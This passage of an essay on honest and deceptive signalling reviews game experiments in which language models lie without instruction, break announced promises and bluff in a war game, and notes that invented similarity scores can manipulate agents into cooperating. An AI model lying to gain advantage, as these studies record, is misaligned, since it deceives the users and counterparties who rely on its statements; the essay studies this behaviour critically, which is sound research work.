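He found one exception to the rule that both sides must gain. When he gave receivers a separate reward for responding to weak signals, as if the same senses also helped them find food, signallers could draw responses that harmed the receivers. These manipulative signals were the costliest.

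Noble's simulations don't count against Grafen's model, which depends on signallers having unequal costs and an incentive to bluff. In the simulations, a call cost every signaller the same, and a signaller without food had nothing to gain by calling.

Robots have evolved to deceive as well as to communicate. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* describes how Floreano and colleagues evolved small colonies of robots that had to find food but couldn't tell it apart from poison in the same area. Colonies that could communicate by sight did significantly better. But in 2007 Floreano, Mitri and Keller described robots that evolved to mislead their rivals, and in 2009 they described robots that evolved to suppress information about food. Both behaviours make sense when robots compete, because a signal that helps a rival hurts the sender.

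Other agents learn during their own lifetimes, by trying actions and repeating the ones that bring more reward. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had such agents negotiate over how to divide a set of goods. The agents could make proposals, which had a fixed meaning in the game, and send free messages, which had no meaning at first. Self-interested agents learned to negotiate fairly through proposals but couldn't make effective use of the free messages. Prosocial agents, which also valued the other side's reward, learned to use the free messages to negotiate as well as possible.

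Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, mention a 2019 experiment in which free messages also failed among self-interested agents. In 2021, however, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that learning agents' free messages carried information even when their interests matched only partly, as long as they overlapped enough.

### Eighteen language models and a guessing game

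Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested whether language models would deceive without being told to. Their definition of deception comes from research on animals and, like Hurd's, doesn't require intention. A false message counts as deceptive if the sender would benefit from the receiver believing it.

The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same option and the other wins if they choose differently. The model's prompt listed the points for each outcome. In one example, the model would earn 20 points and the other player none if both chose A. The model chose A or B and then wrote a message to the other player, which would choose last. The message cost nothing to write, and the other player could neither check it before choosing nor punish a lie in a later round.

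The players' interests are completely opposed, so theory predicts that messages will carry no information. The model might, for example, earn 20 points when the choices match and nothing when they differ.

| Share of messages that are false | Model's average points if the other player believes every message | Model's average points if the other player knows how often the model lies |
|---|---|---|
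| 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 18 | 2 |

An informed opponent can learn as much from a player that nearly always lies as from one that nearly always tells the truth, by assuming the opposite of what the liar says. The opponent learns nothing only if the player lies 50% of the time.

Taylor and Bergen tested the original game and four variations, each of which changed one thing about it. They ran each of these five conditions 144 times on each of 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, for a total of 12,960 trials. A person and another language model classified each message by the choice it stated, and a second person helped settle their 846 disagreements.

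| Change to the game | What a lie could gain | Models that lied significantly less, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Both players do best by choosing A together (Stag Hunt) | Usually little | 4 |
| Every outcome is worth 0 points | Nothing | 11 |
| The other player chooses before the model sends its message | Nothing | 11 |
| The prompt adds "Remember that lying is morally wrong" | As much as before | 8 |

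Every model lied in at least some conditions, and many lied more when a lie could help them. The clearest test changed the order of play so that the message came too late to matter, but kept the points the same. If the lies were just careless mistakes, they should have been about as common in that condition.

The comparison with Stag Hunt is less clear. Taylor and Bergen list four models that lied less in that game, but they mention only one in their discussion. In 244 Stag Hunt trials, a model announced A, the cooperative choice, and then chose B, the safe one. Only 66 lies went the other way. Together these lies make up about 12% of the Stag Hunt trials. A model might choose B in case its partner doesn't choose A, but if B's payoff is the same whatever the partner does, the model gains nothing by lying.

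Models that did better on two reasoning tests generally adjusted their lying more to the situation. Four of the six correlations were significant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.59. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, lied much more in Matching Pennies than similar models without this training. But the reasoning models also received more training overall, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Size alone didn't explain the differences, since lying rose and fell unpredictably across the Gemma models, which differ mainly in size.

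Small changes in wording also had large effects. With the moral reminder, GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying entirely in Matching Pennies, while Llama 3 70B continued to lie fairly often. But Llama's lying fell significantly when Taylor and Bergen told it more explicitly what the other player knew.

### Promises the models didn't make

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, would keep public promises in six games with three, four or five players. Each model made its actual choice after reading a prompt that contained its own announcement and those of the other players.

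The table gives an example from each game with four players, and assumes that the other three keep their promises.

| Game | Rule | Broken promise | Gain to the model | Loss to each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteers get 0, and the rest get 1 if anybody volunteers or −5 if nobody does | Doesn't volunteer, although another player does | 1 | 0 |
| Diner's Dilemma | Players split the bill; a dish worth 10 costs 8 and a dish worth 5 costs 2 | Orders the expensive dish instead of the cheap one | 3.5 | 1.5 |
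| El Farol Bar | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 | Goes when everybody else stays home | 10 | 0 |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Players catch up to 5 fish each, but all get nothing if the total is above 12 | Catches 5 instead of 2 when the others catch 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Public Goods | Players put up to 5 tokens in a pool, which grows by half and is split equally | Puts in nothing instead of 5 | 3.125 | 1.875 |
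| Weakest Link | Each player gets 3 times the lowest effort, minus 2 times its own | Cuts its effort from 5 to 2 when the lowest effort is 2 | 6 | 0 |

The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases on average. They took 72.9% of their opportunities to gain by breaking a promise without harming the group, and 38.4% of their opportunities to gain by breaking one at the group's expense. The lower rate for harmful gains might suggest some restraint, though both rates are reduced because a model sometimes had both options and could take only one.

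The models didn't choose the promises they broke, so the 56.6% average is weaker evidence of dishonesty than it may seem. Shi and colleagues assigned every possible announcement in turn, including foolish ones, so that all models would face the same choices. An agent could pick the best action given the others' announcements and ignore its own. If all possible announcements come up equally often, its action will differ from its announcement half the time in the three games with two options and five sixths of the time in the three with six. The average is 66.7%, the same rate Shi and colleagues report for GPT-5-mini at every group size.

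Eight of the nine models scored between 54% and 68%, which could mean either that they broke their word for gain or that they hardly treated the announcement as a promise. Only the smallest Qwen model, at 29.4%, often stuck to the announcement.

Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. Most models usually showed little or no sign of awareness that they were breaking a promise. This fits the idea that they ignored the announcement. However, the models were prompted for only brief reasoning, so a model may have taken the promise into account without mentioning it.

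The announcements were free, and the rules did not penalise breaking them. Each game had only one round and the other players existed only as text in the prompt, so none of them could check the model's choice in time to respond. The model was also prompted to maximise its own payout. In economic theory, a self-interested player has no reason to keep a promise under these conditions, so it would have been more surprising if GPT-5-mini had kept most of its promises.

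### Twenty agents that announce their attacks

A lie can become costly when agents meet again. In Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues' *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), 20 copies of GPT-5-mini played a war game for up to 40 turns. Each had about five neighbours and started with 5 units of polluting industry, 10 of clean industry and 5 of military force. An agent could build more units or attack a neighbour. For example, an agent that attacked with 8 units of force against 5 would have 3 left and could take up to 3 units of industry. Polluting industry and excess military force used up a shared biosphere, and all agents lost if it ran out. The researchers falsely told the agents that the biosphere could be restored.

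In most versions of the game, each agent told its neighbours which agent, if any, it planned to attack next turn. These declarations were free to make, and the rules set no penalty for lying. But neighbours could see one turn later whether the agent had done what it said, and they could stop believing a liar or attack it.

Agents' declarations were false 44% of the time even when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% of the time when it explicitly allowed lying. Most false declarations were bluffs, in which an agent threatened an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations, though this figure would also be low if they seldom promised peace.

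The 44% figure probably overstates how often agents misrepresented their plans, because Bhandary and colleagues counted any mismatch between declaration and action as a lie, including a change of plan. An agent declared its attack a turn in advance, and by the time it acted, its target might have built up more force or a weaker neighbour might have appeared. A researcher could separate lies from changes of plan by asking each agent privately for its plan when it makes its declaration.

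The declarations changed the games, whether or not they were true. With them, the share of games in which the biosphere ran out fell from 40% to 7%, and the average share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 26% to 42%. But attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per game, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

Neighbours may still have learned something from declarations that were often false. An agent with five neighbours has six options, counting no attack. If all six were equally likely, a guess would be right 17% of the time, so declarations that are true 35% of the time would still help. This resembles a partly honest equilibrium, but nobody showed that the agents had reached one. The agents followed the same prompt throughout and had no training that would make successful strategies more common.

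In some games the prompt also included a summary of how truthful each neighbour had been. The overall lie rate barely changed, although promises of peace followed by attacks became even rarer. One would have expected less lying, because in Silk and colleagues' model honesty can be the better strategy if liars lose the trust of partners they will meet again. Perhaps an agent lost little when its neighbours stopped believing its threats. And because most agents lied often, a bad record would not have made one stand out.

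The record of past truthfulness seemed to help the group. With it, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 54% among agents without permission to lie, and from 46% to 61% among those with permission. Groups with permission to lie also had more survivors and a healthier biosphere, despite more attacks. Bhandary and colleagues didn't establish why, so their results are a poor basis for claiming that more honesty would always have made the group better off.

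In another test, some agents were told how much of the biosphere remained. When the biosphere started out large, these agents left 57% of it, compared with 73% for agents without the information. When it started out small, the informed agents made fewer attacks, but the biosphere still ran out in every game. The lie rate stayed between 65% and 70%. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the information reduced depletion. Each comparison used five games per condition.

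### Numbers with no agreed meaning

The messages in these experiments were in ordinary language, so the models didn't have to work out what they meant. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) instead told pairs of agents to send each other ten numbers of up to three digits, without saying what the numbers should mean. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model, which was GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3. The prompt gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality.

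The pairs played four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got a penalty of 1 if both cooperated and 3 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, it got no penalty and the other got a penalty of 5. The other three games used rewards.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates and the other doesn't | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift | 3 each | 1 for the cooperator, 5 for the other | 0 each |
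| Stag Hunt | 4 each | 0 for the cooperator, 3 for the other | 2 each |
| Harmony | 5 each | 2 for the cooperator, 3 for the other | 1 each |

For comparison, some pairs exchanged ordinary language, some sent no messages, and some received random numbers from an outside source. Others had to write random numbers themselves, with no instruction to communicate. The study covered 26,880 games, each with either one or ten rounds.

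The models mostly sent numbers from the payoffs they were given. In single-round games, the five most common numbers made up at least 65% of what each model sent in each game. In Snowdrift, the most frequent exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent was a row of 3s answered by a row of 5s. An agent earns 3 from mutual cooperation and 5 from successful betrayal.

A receiver may recognise a pattern in an exchange and still be unable to predict what the sender will do. In Stag Hunt, the same pair of personalities often exchanged 4s and 3s. In the 18 single-round games with this exchange, the agent that sent the 4s cooperated nine times, so a receiver could use the exchange to predict that agent's choice no better than by chance.

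Buscemi and colleagues also tested whether receivers' choices varied with the numbers they received. They ran a separate test for each combination of model, game and personalities with enough data. About 5% of these tests would be positive by chance. In single-round games, 21 of 60 tests were positive when agents had been told to communicate, compared with none of 53 when the numbers were random and came from outside.

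Agents that only had to write random numbers had almost the same result, 23 of 57. Those numbers could at most be cues. The receivers may not even have been responding to the messages. The second agent saw the first agent's numbers before writing its own. If the second agent echoed them, the first agent's choice could match the numbers it received just because both were related to the numbers it had sent. Swapping messages between otherwise identical games before the agents chose would help rule this out.

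The effects on cooperation differed in direction. Two selfish GPT-4o agents never cooperated in the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma without messages, but cooperated 14% of the time when they could use ordinary language. Selfish DeepSeek agents cooperated 33% of the time with ordinary language and an average of 74% of the time in the other conditions. Selfish Claude agents cooperated 2% of the time with ordinary language and 53% of the time when they exchanged numbers.

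Messages had no cost, and in ten-round games each agent could compare its partner's past messages and choices. But the messages were numbers with no agreed meaning, so they couldn't be false, and a lie had no clear definition and no cost. The experiment therefore measures influence and cooperation more directly than honesty.

### Truthful without a reason

If free messages between self-interested players with opposed interests carry no information, language models playing Matching Pennies should lie about half the time. The most deceptive models in Taylor and Bergen's study lied about that often, and others lied less. An opponent that believed every message from a model that lied only 20% of the time would win 80% of the rounds, an advantage that a self-interested player would not give away.

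The models also tended to tell the truth when it gained them nothing. When every outcome was worth 0 points, any mixture of truth and lies was consistent with theory. Yet 11 of the 18 models lied less in these trials than in Matching Pennies, where even the most deceptive models lied only about half the time. These 11 must therefore have avoided lying in most of the zero-point trials.

Training plausibly explains this. People usually write what they believe, so a program trained on their text may learn to state its choice accurately unless something pushes it to do otherwise. Developers also train models to be honest. The moral reminder reduced lying in eight models without changing any payoff, which supports this explanation. Taylor and Bergen also found that reasoning models wrote longer reasoning before a false message than before a true one, and suggest training for honesty may conflict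 with training for good reasoning.

In one of Buscemi and colleagues' examples, a selfish GPT-4o agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma told its partner that it preferred betrayal, and then betrayed it. A self-interested player would gain nothing by announcing this and might discourage a partner from cooperating. A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

Cao and colleagues' agents started with meaningless symbols and no tendency to be honest, so their messages could gain a meaning only if both sender and receiver found them useful. A language model's words already have meanings, and its tendency to use them honestly may survive in games where it could never have evolved. Further training that rewarded only winning could remove this tendency, since the model would lie more if lying helped it win. None of the experiments on language models trained the models on the games.

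Receivers would benefit from signallers that were honest without an incentive, but trusting signals without good reason would expose them to exploitation. In Noble's simulation, receivers that had another reason to respond to weak signals became easy to manipulate. A language model might be similarly easy to manipulate if its training on cooperative text and instructions makes it accept what it reads.

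The experiments provide little evidence on whether models are too trusting. Taylor and Bergen assumed a receiver that believes what it is told, and didn't measure how receivers responded. In Shi and colleagues' games, the other players existed only as descriptions. Declarations clearly affected Bhandary and colleagues' agents, but it can be sensible to trust a declaration that is true 56% of the time.

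The invented herd would make a simple test of a model's credulity. The model could play the predator, which should spare leaping gazelles as long as fewer than 40% of the leapers are slow. The researchers could raise that share gradually and show the model the outcome of past chases. The model would be too trusting if it still spared leapers when the share was well above 40%, and too suspicious if it chased them when the share was well below 40%.

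### What a toy game can show

These experiments show that some language models send false messages without being told to lie, and that many do so more often when lying might benefit them. They don't give a reliable estimate of how often deployed agents lie, because changing the game, the definition of lying or the prompt can affect the results as much as changing the model. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% of its assigned promises in one experiment. In another, it made false declarations 44% of the time, or 65% when the prompt allowed lying.

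A game may also make lying seem acceptable. People who bluff at poker don't necessarily lie to their customers, and a model trained on text about strategic games may treat a false message as a legitimate move. Taylor and Bergen point out that games like theirs probably appear in the training data, although versions with free-form messages are much rarer. The model may therefore be imitating how people play such games, and its messages would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves when it negotiates a contract or reports on its own work.

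But some deployed agents will face a similar conflict. An agent that negotiates a price for its user has private information and may gain if the other side believes something false. Taylor and Bergen's results are a reason to test such agents for lying even when nobody has told them to lie. A useful test would keep the real task and instructions and change only whether a lie could help, as Taylor and Bergen did by changing the order of play.

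Lying may also cost more outside the laboratory, where a buyer may inspect the goods and a company may be liable for what its agent promises. None of the experiments set a known penalty for lying. Researchers could vary such a penalty to test the theory's central prediction that lying should fall sharply once it costs more than it gains. If lying fell sharply well before that point, or continued well beyond it, the payoffs alone would not explain the model's behaviour.

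The results may not hold for newer models. Many of the models Taylor and Bergen tested date from 2023 and 2024, and even the newest in Shi and colleagues' study are older than the leading models of October 2026. The link between reasoning ability and selective lying suggests that newer models might lie more when lying benefits them. But their training for honesty may also differ, and the link is based on only 17 models.

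Among the more recent models that Shi and colleagues tested, GPT-5 broke fewer of its assigned promises than the smaller GPT-5-mini but more than the still smaller GPT-5-nano, so the rate didn't simply rise with capability. Their 56.6% can't be compared with the earlier lie rates to find a trend, because Taylor and Bergen's models wrote their own messages. Their code is public, so other researchers could run the same games on new models, but repeating the tests on old ones may be harder. Claude 3 Sonnet was no longer publicly available when Taylor and Bergen ran the reasoning tests, so they left it out of that comparison.

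## Making false claims expensive for software agents

A gazelle cannot change its speed between the leap and the chase, but a software agent that promises to finish a job by Friday can break the promise after the customer has paid, or its owner can give it new instructions. A signal of ability has to be one that less able senders would lose too much by giving, whereas a signal of intention has to show that the sender will still want to keep its word when the time comes.

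People often try to show their quality and their interest at the same time. Job applicants used cover letters to show employers both, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter*.

Words alone are weak evidence of intention. Buscemi and colleagues let pairs of language models talk before a one-round game. The pairs cooperated at least 98% of the time on average when the prompts made both agents cooperative. If one agent was selfish, the rate was between 27% and 51% in three of the four games.

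### Sinking costs and tying hands

Governments have the same difficulty when they threaten each other, because a government that would never fight still wants its rival to believe that it would. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a threat believable. Leaders can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as a troop mobilisation, or they can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they don't follow through. For example, a leader who makes a threat in public may lose voters' support by backing down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

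Real actions often combine the two. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens but also raises the chance of winning a war. In his model, which includes both effects, leaders sometimes bluff.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of cost. A sender pays instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base, in the future whatever happens. It pays reducible costs immediately, but can recover them by doing what it said it would. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made signals more credible when they were high, but only reducible costs did so when they were low. The experiments measured whether people believed the signals, so they don't show which kind of cost does most to keep senders honest.

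An invented example shows why the difference matters for software. A customer hires an agent and pays it in advance. An honest agent gains 10 by doing the job, while a dishonest one gains 20 by delivering fake work.

| Cost | Honest agent's gain | Dishonest agent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 |
| Every agent pays 15 in advance | −5 | 5 |
| Only agents that cheat pay 25 | 10 | −5 |

A sunk cost of 15 drives away the honest agents and keeps the dishonest ones, just as stotting would deter only the fast gazelles if it cost every gazelle the same. To deter only dishonest agents, a sunk cost would have to be more than 20 for them and less than 10 for honest agents. A cost that falls only on cheats avoids this problem but requires someone to detect the cheating.

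### Job applications after ChatGPT

A worker spends time tailoring a job application whether or not the employer hires him. As in Spence's model, a tailored application can show ability if more capable workers can write one with less effort. Language models have made tailoring easy for everyone. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the effect on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire workers for short jobs.

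Galdin and Silbert analysed about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each application consisted of a short written proposal and a bid, the price the worker asked. A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they responded to the particular job. A proposal that was almost a copy of another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The website also recorded how much time passed between a worker opening the job post and applying, which Galdin and Silbert used as a measure of effort. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that time averaged just under a minute and a half.

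The table compares the period before ChatGPT with the last four months of the data. The price cut is the reduction in a worker's bid that would have raised the chance of being hired as much as a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut worth as much as a better proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
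| Increase in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Proposal scores varied more after ChatGPT's release than before, but employers could learn less from the differences. Before the release, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores. Proposals written with the website's own AI tool had an average score of 11.88, and among these, the ones that took longer scored lower.

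Employers still preferred high-scoring proposals in 2024, although the scores no longer predicted good work. Perhaps employers had not fully adjusted. The scores may also still be weakly linked to good work, since a sample of only 1,659 hired workers is too small to rule that out. The data are consistent with each extra point of score raising the chance of good work by up to about half a percentage point, but not by the earlier 1.7 percentage points.

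Language models may also have changed the market in other ways, such as by making workers more productive. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, leaving employers slightly better off despite hiring less able workers. The simulation removed the signal completely, although it had only weakened in the real market, and the researchers inferred each worker's ability from bids and effort.

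The signal matters because employers have little time to investigate applicants. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin says employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes.

*Labor market signals* (2026) also found that language models made applications less informative. The models improved weaker applicants' letters the most, but this didn't lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people. That helps applicants who write their own letters only if recruiters can tell who wrote them.

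### Puzzles that put a price on messages

If software makes a signal free, one remedy is to add an artificial cost. Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed this for email in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message, and the recipient's mail program would discard any message without a correct solution.

The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve but easy to check. One of Dwork and Naor's examples uses square roots with remainders. A small version is to find a number whose square leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. Finding the answer, 5, takes some searching, but anyone can check it with one multiplication, since 25 is 23 + 2. With a prime number of 1,024 binary digits in place of 23, solving the puzzle takes about a thousand multiplications or more, while checking it still takes one.

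Solving puzzles in bulk must also take about as much work per puzzle as solving one. Dwork and Naor made each puzzle depend on the message, the time and the recipient, so a sender couldn't reuse a solution. They suggested a puzzle might take 10 seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. At that rate, sending a letter to a friend would take 10 seconds of computing, while sending a million advertisements would take about 116 days.

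The puzzle takes an advertiser as much computing per message as it takes a friend. As in the Sir Philip Sidney game, an equal burden can still work because honest senders gain the most. A letter to a friend is worth more than 10 seconds of computing, while one advertisement among a million probably isn't. But an agent that lies to win a contract may gain more than an honest one, and the puzzle would then deter the honest agent first. Solving the puzzle proves that the sender used computing power, but it is no evidence that the message is true.

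Dwork and Naor recognised that some bulk mail is welcome, such as conference announcements. Their puzzles could include a secret shortcut, which an authority would use to solve them with little computation for senders who paid a fee. Recipients could also exempt senders they knew.

### Reputations that agents can discard

A reputation constrains an agent if others treat the agent worse after it cheats. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked what happens if the agent can return under a new name. They mention a woman who told false stories in an online support group for people with eating disorders. When the group expelled her, she joined other groups and continued.

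In their model, players meet random partners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Players can see every past move made under a partner's current name. Each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

If names are permanent, players can deter cheating by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. A player who cheats gets 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. In the next round it has to cooperate while its partner cheats, so it gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average as long as players have at least an even chance of staying for another round.

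If new names are free, an agent that cheats can avoid punishment by coming back as a newcomer. Other agents can protect themselves by treating all newcomers badly. A newcomer then has to let an established agent cheat it before others will cooperate with it. An agent that cheated and then changed its name would have to go through this again, so it would gain nothing overall.

Honest newcomers also suffer under this arrangement. When an established player cheats a newcomer, their combined gain is 1 instead of 2. If a tenth of the players were new in each round, 18% of random pairs would include one newcomer and one established player. Even if all other pairs cooperated, the group would gain 9% less than under full cooperation.

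Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better if names are free and players occasionally make mistakes. For example, players could agree to stop cooperating with everyone as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this prevents cheating without harming newcomers, but a single mistake or malicious player would end all cooperation.

New names are even easier to get for software agents. An owner can start a thousand copies of an agent under different names and have them vouch for each other. Friedman and Resnick suggested that an organisation could issue each person only one name per community, without revealing who the person is. For software agents, the organisation would have to issue names to owners, because programs are easy to copy.

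Permanent names may still not be enough to deter lying. In the war game described earlier, agents kept their identities and could see how truthful their neighbours had been, yet they lied about as often as before.

### A deposit that liars lose

An agent that posts a bond deposits an amount B before starting a job and gets the money back unless a judge finds that it lied. The deposit fits Quek's definition of a reducible cost. Its effect doesn't depend on whether the agent will need a good reputation later.

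Let g be what a dishonest agent gains from the job and d the chance that the judge catches it. It can expect to lose d × B, so it will stay away if

d × B > g, which means B > g/d

Let v be what an honest agent gains from the job and f the chance that the judge wrongly finds it guilty. It will take part if

f × B < v, which means B < v/f

Suppose that g is 20 and v is 10, as before, and that the judge catches 25% of liars and wrongly condemns 2% of honest agents. The bond then has to be between 80 and 500.

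| Bond | Honest agent's average gain | Dishonest agent's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 8 | −5 |
| 400 | 2 | −80 |
| 600 | −2 | −130 |

A bond just above 80 is best for honest agents, because a larger one only increases what they lose when the judge makes a mistake.

A suitable bond exists only if d/f is greater than g/v. In the example, the judge is 12.5 times as likely to punish a liar as an honest agent, and the liar has twice as much to gain. As with stotting, the cost has to differ more between the two types than the benefit does. If the judge punished only 4% of liars, or punished 12.5% of honest agents, no bond would deter liars without also deterring honest agents.

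The bond therefore depends on a reliable judge. If customers both judged the work and kept forfeited bonds, they would gain by accusing honest agents. An independent judge must be able to tell good work from bad, which may be expensive. If customers could easily do this themselves, they could check the work before paying instead of requiring a bond.

Bonds deter small lies better than large ones. With the same judge and honest agents, no bond could deter a lie worth more than 125, because the bond would have to exceed 500 and honest agents would leave.

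An agent that can do many jobs at once also needs a larger bond. Suppose it posts a single bond of 100 for ten jobs, cheats on all of them, and loses the bond if the judge catches it even once. If the judge examines each job independently, the agent has a 94% chance of losing 100, but it gains 200. The bond would have to exceed about 212 to deter it.

The formula also assumes that whoever controls the agent's behaviour cares about the money. An owner who could lose a deposit has a reason to choose and instruct an agent carefully. But the effect of a moral reminder showed that a language model's lying doesn't depend only on payoffs, and a model that isn't trying to earn money has no reason of its own to avoid losing the deposit.

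### Inspecting code and records

A customer could examine an agent before relying on it, instead of punishing it for lying afterwards. If a short program always returns the payment when the work fails a test, a customer who reads the program doesn't need to trust a promise of a refund. The code would be a kind of index, because the program's behaviour depends directly on it.

The customer must still be sure that this is the program that will run, and that nobody will alter it afterwards. For agents based on language models, the inspector needs much more than the program. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) notes that two such agents are identical only if they share the underlying model, its numerical precision, the surrounding software and the instructions. Even with all of this, an inspector may not be able to predict what the model will do. An owner may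 also have good reasons to keep the instructions secret, for example if they include the highest price the agent may pay.

Records of past behaviour are easier to use. On Freelancer.com, the time workers spent on an application still predicted good work in 2024, when the quality of the proposal no longer did. Employers cannot see this time, so workers have nothing to gain by faking it. If the website showed it, employers might benefit for a while, but workers could soon learn to leave the page open before applying.

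Inspectors can also draw the wrong conclusions. Kundu and colleagues had language models read each other's answers and reasoning on several tests and judge how similar they were. On a set of very difficult academic questions, the models rated each other as highly similar even though their answers often disagreed. They gave lower ratings when they saw only the answers, so reading the reasoning seems to have made them overlook the disagreement.

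### Agents that think alike

Kundu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models would cooperate if told they were similar to each other. The models played a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 points and the other gets none. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points.

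Cheating is normally the better choice whatever the other player does. But if both players make decisions in the same way, a player that cooperates can expect the other to cooperate too, and both will get 2 instead of 1. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theorists think it is, because a player's choice is evidence of what the other will do, while causal decision theorists think it isn't, because neither choice affects the other.

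The researchers told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% similar to the models' own. They sampled each decision 10 times.

| Model | No mention of similarity | As the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Almost never cooperates | Cooperation rises from 0% to 100%, which it reaches at a similarity of 60% to 80% |
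| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Almost never cooperates | Cooperation peaks at 70% when the similarity is 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Almost never cooperates | No change |
| GPT-4o | Often cooperates and often cheats | Cooperation rises slowly |

Some models apparently treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. If such a model expects the other player to cheat otherwise, cooperating at a similarity of s brings 2s points on average and cheating brings 1, so the model should cooperate when s is above 50%. If it instead expects the other player to make the opposite choice otherwise, the threshold is 75%. Examples of both assumptions appear in the models' written reasoning. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own, so it cheated even at a similarity of 100%.

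As one would expect from this reasoning, raising the benefit of cooperation reduced the lower threshold. It fell from 50% to 20% when each player got 3 extra points if the other cooperated. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once similarity reached between 10% and 30%. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

The source of the score had little effect on whether the models cooperated. The researchers told five of them that it was based on a particular test, such as moral dilemmas, personality questions or academic problems. In two versions, the score supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how an agent will act. Gemini and Claude still cooperated. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score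 was 100%. In the original experiment, Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they were told that the similarity score was unavailable.

A similarity score therefore works more like a free signal than a costly one. An agent would lose nothing by falsely claiming to be like its partner, and if the partner believed it, the agent could cheat and get 3 points. Kundu and colleagues warn that people could use invented scores to manipulate deployed agents.

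Other scores were based on the models' actual answers. When the scores measured how often the models gave the same answers to moral dilemmas, the players earned 1.73 points each on average, which means they cooperated most of the time. The players earned only 1.02 when the scores used difficult academic questions, on which the models often disagreed. When the models judged their own similarity on those questions, the average rose to 1.62. The models did well because they were all easily persuaded to cooperate, and a player that always cheated could have exploited them.

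In a rough comparison with other ways to make language models cooperate, scores based on the models' own judgements ranked from first to fourth, depending on the test and what the models were shown. The best version did about as well as letting the models make contracts, while the worst ranked between reputation and repeated play.

### Waste, wealth and collusion

Dwork and Naor admitted that solving their puzzles "serves no useful purpose" except as a deterrent, and hoped somebody would design puzzles with useful solutions. If senders could sell the solutions, however, sending junk mail would become cheaper again. Friedman and Resnick criticize websites that require a long registration to discourage people from changing names as similarly wasteful. A registration fee wastes less, because somebody else receives the money. An honest agent that posts a bond usually gets it back, so it mainly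 loses the use of the money in the meantime.

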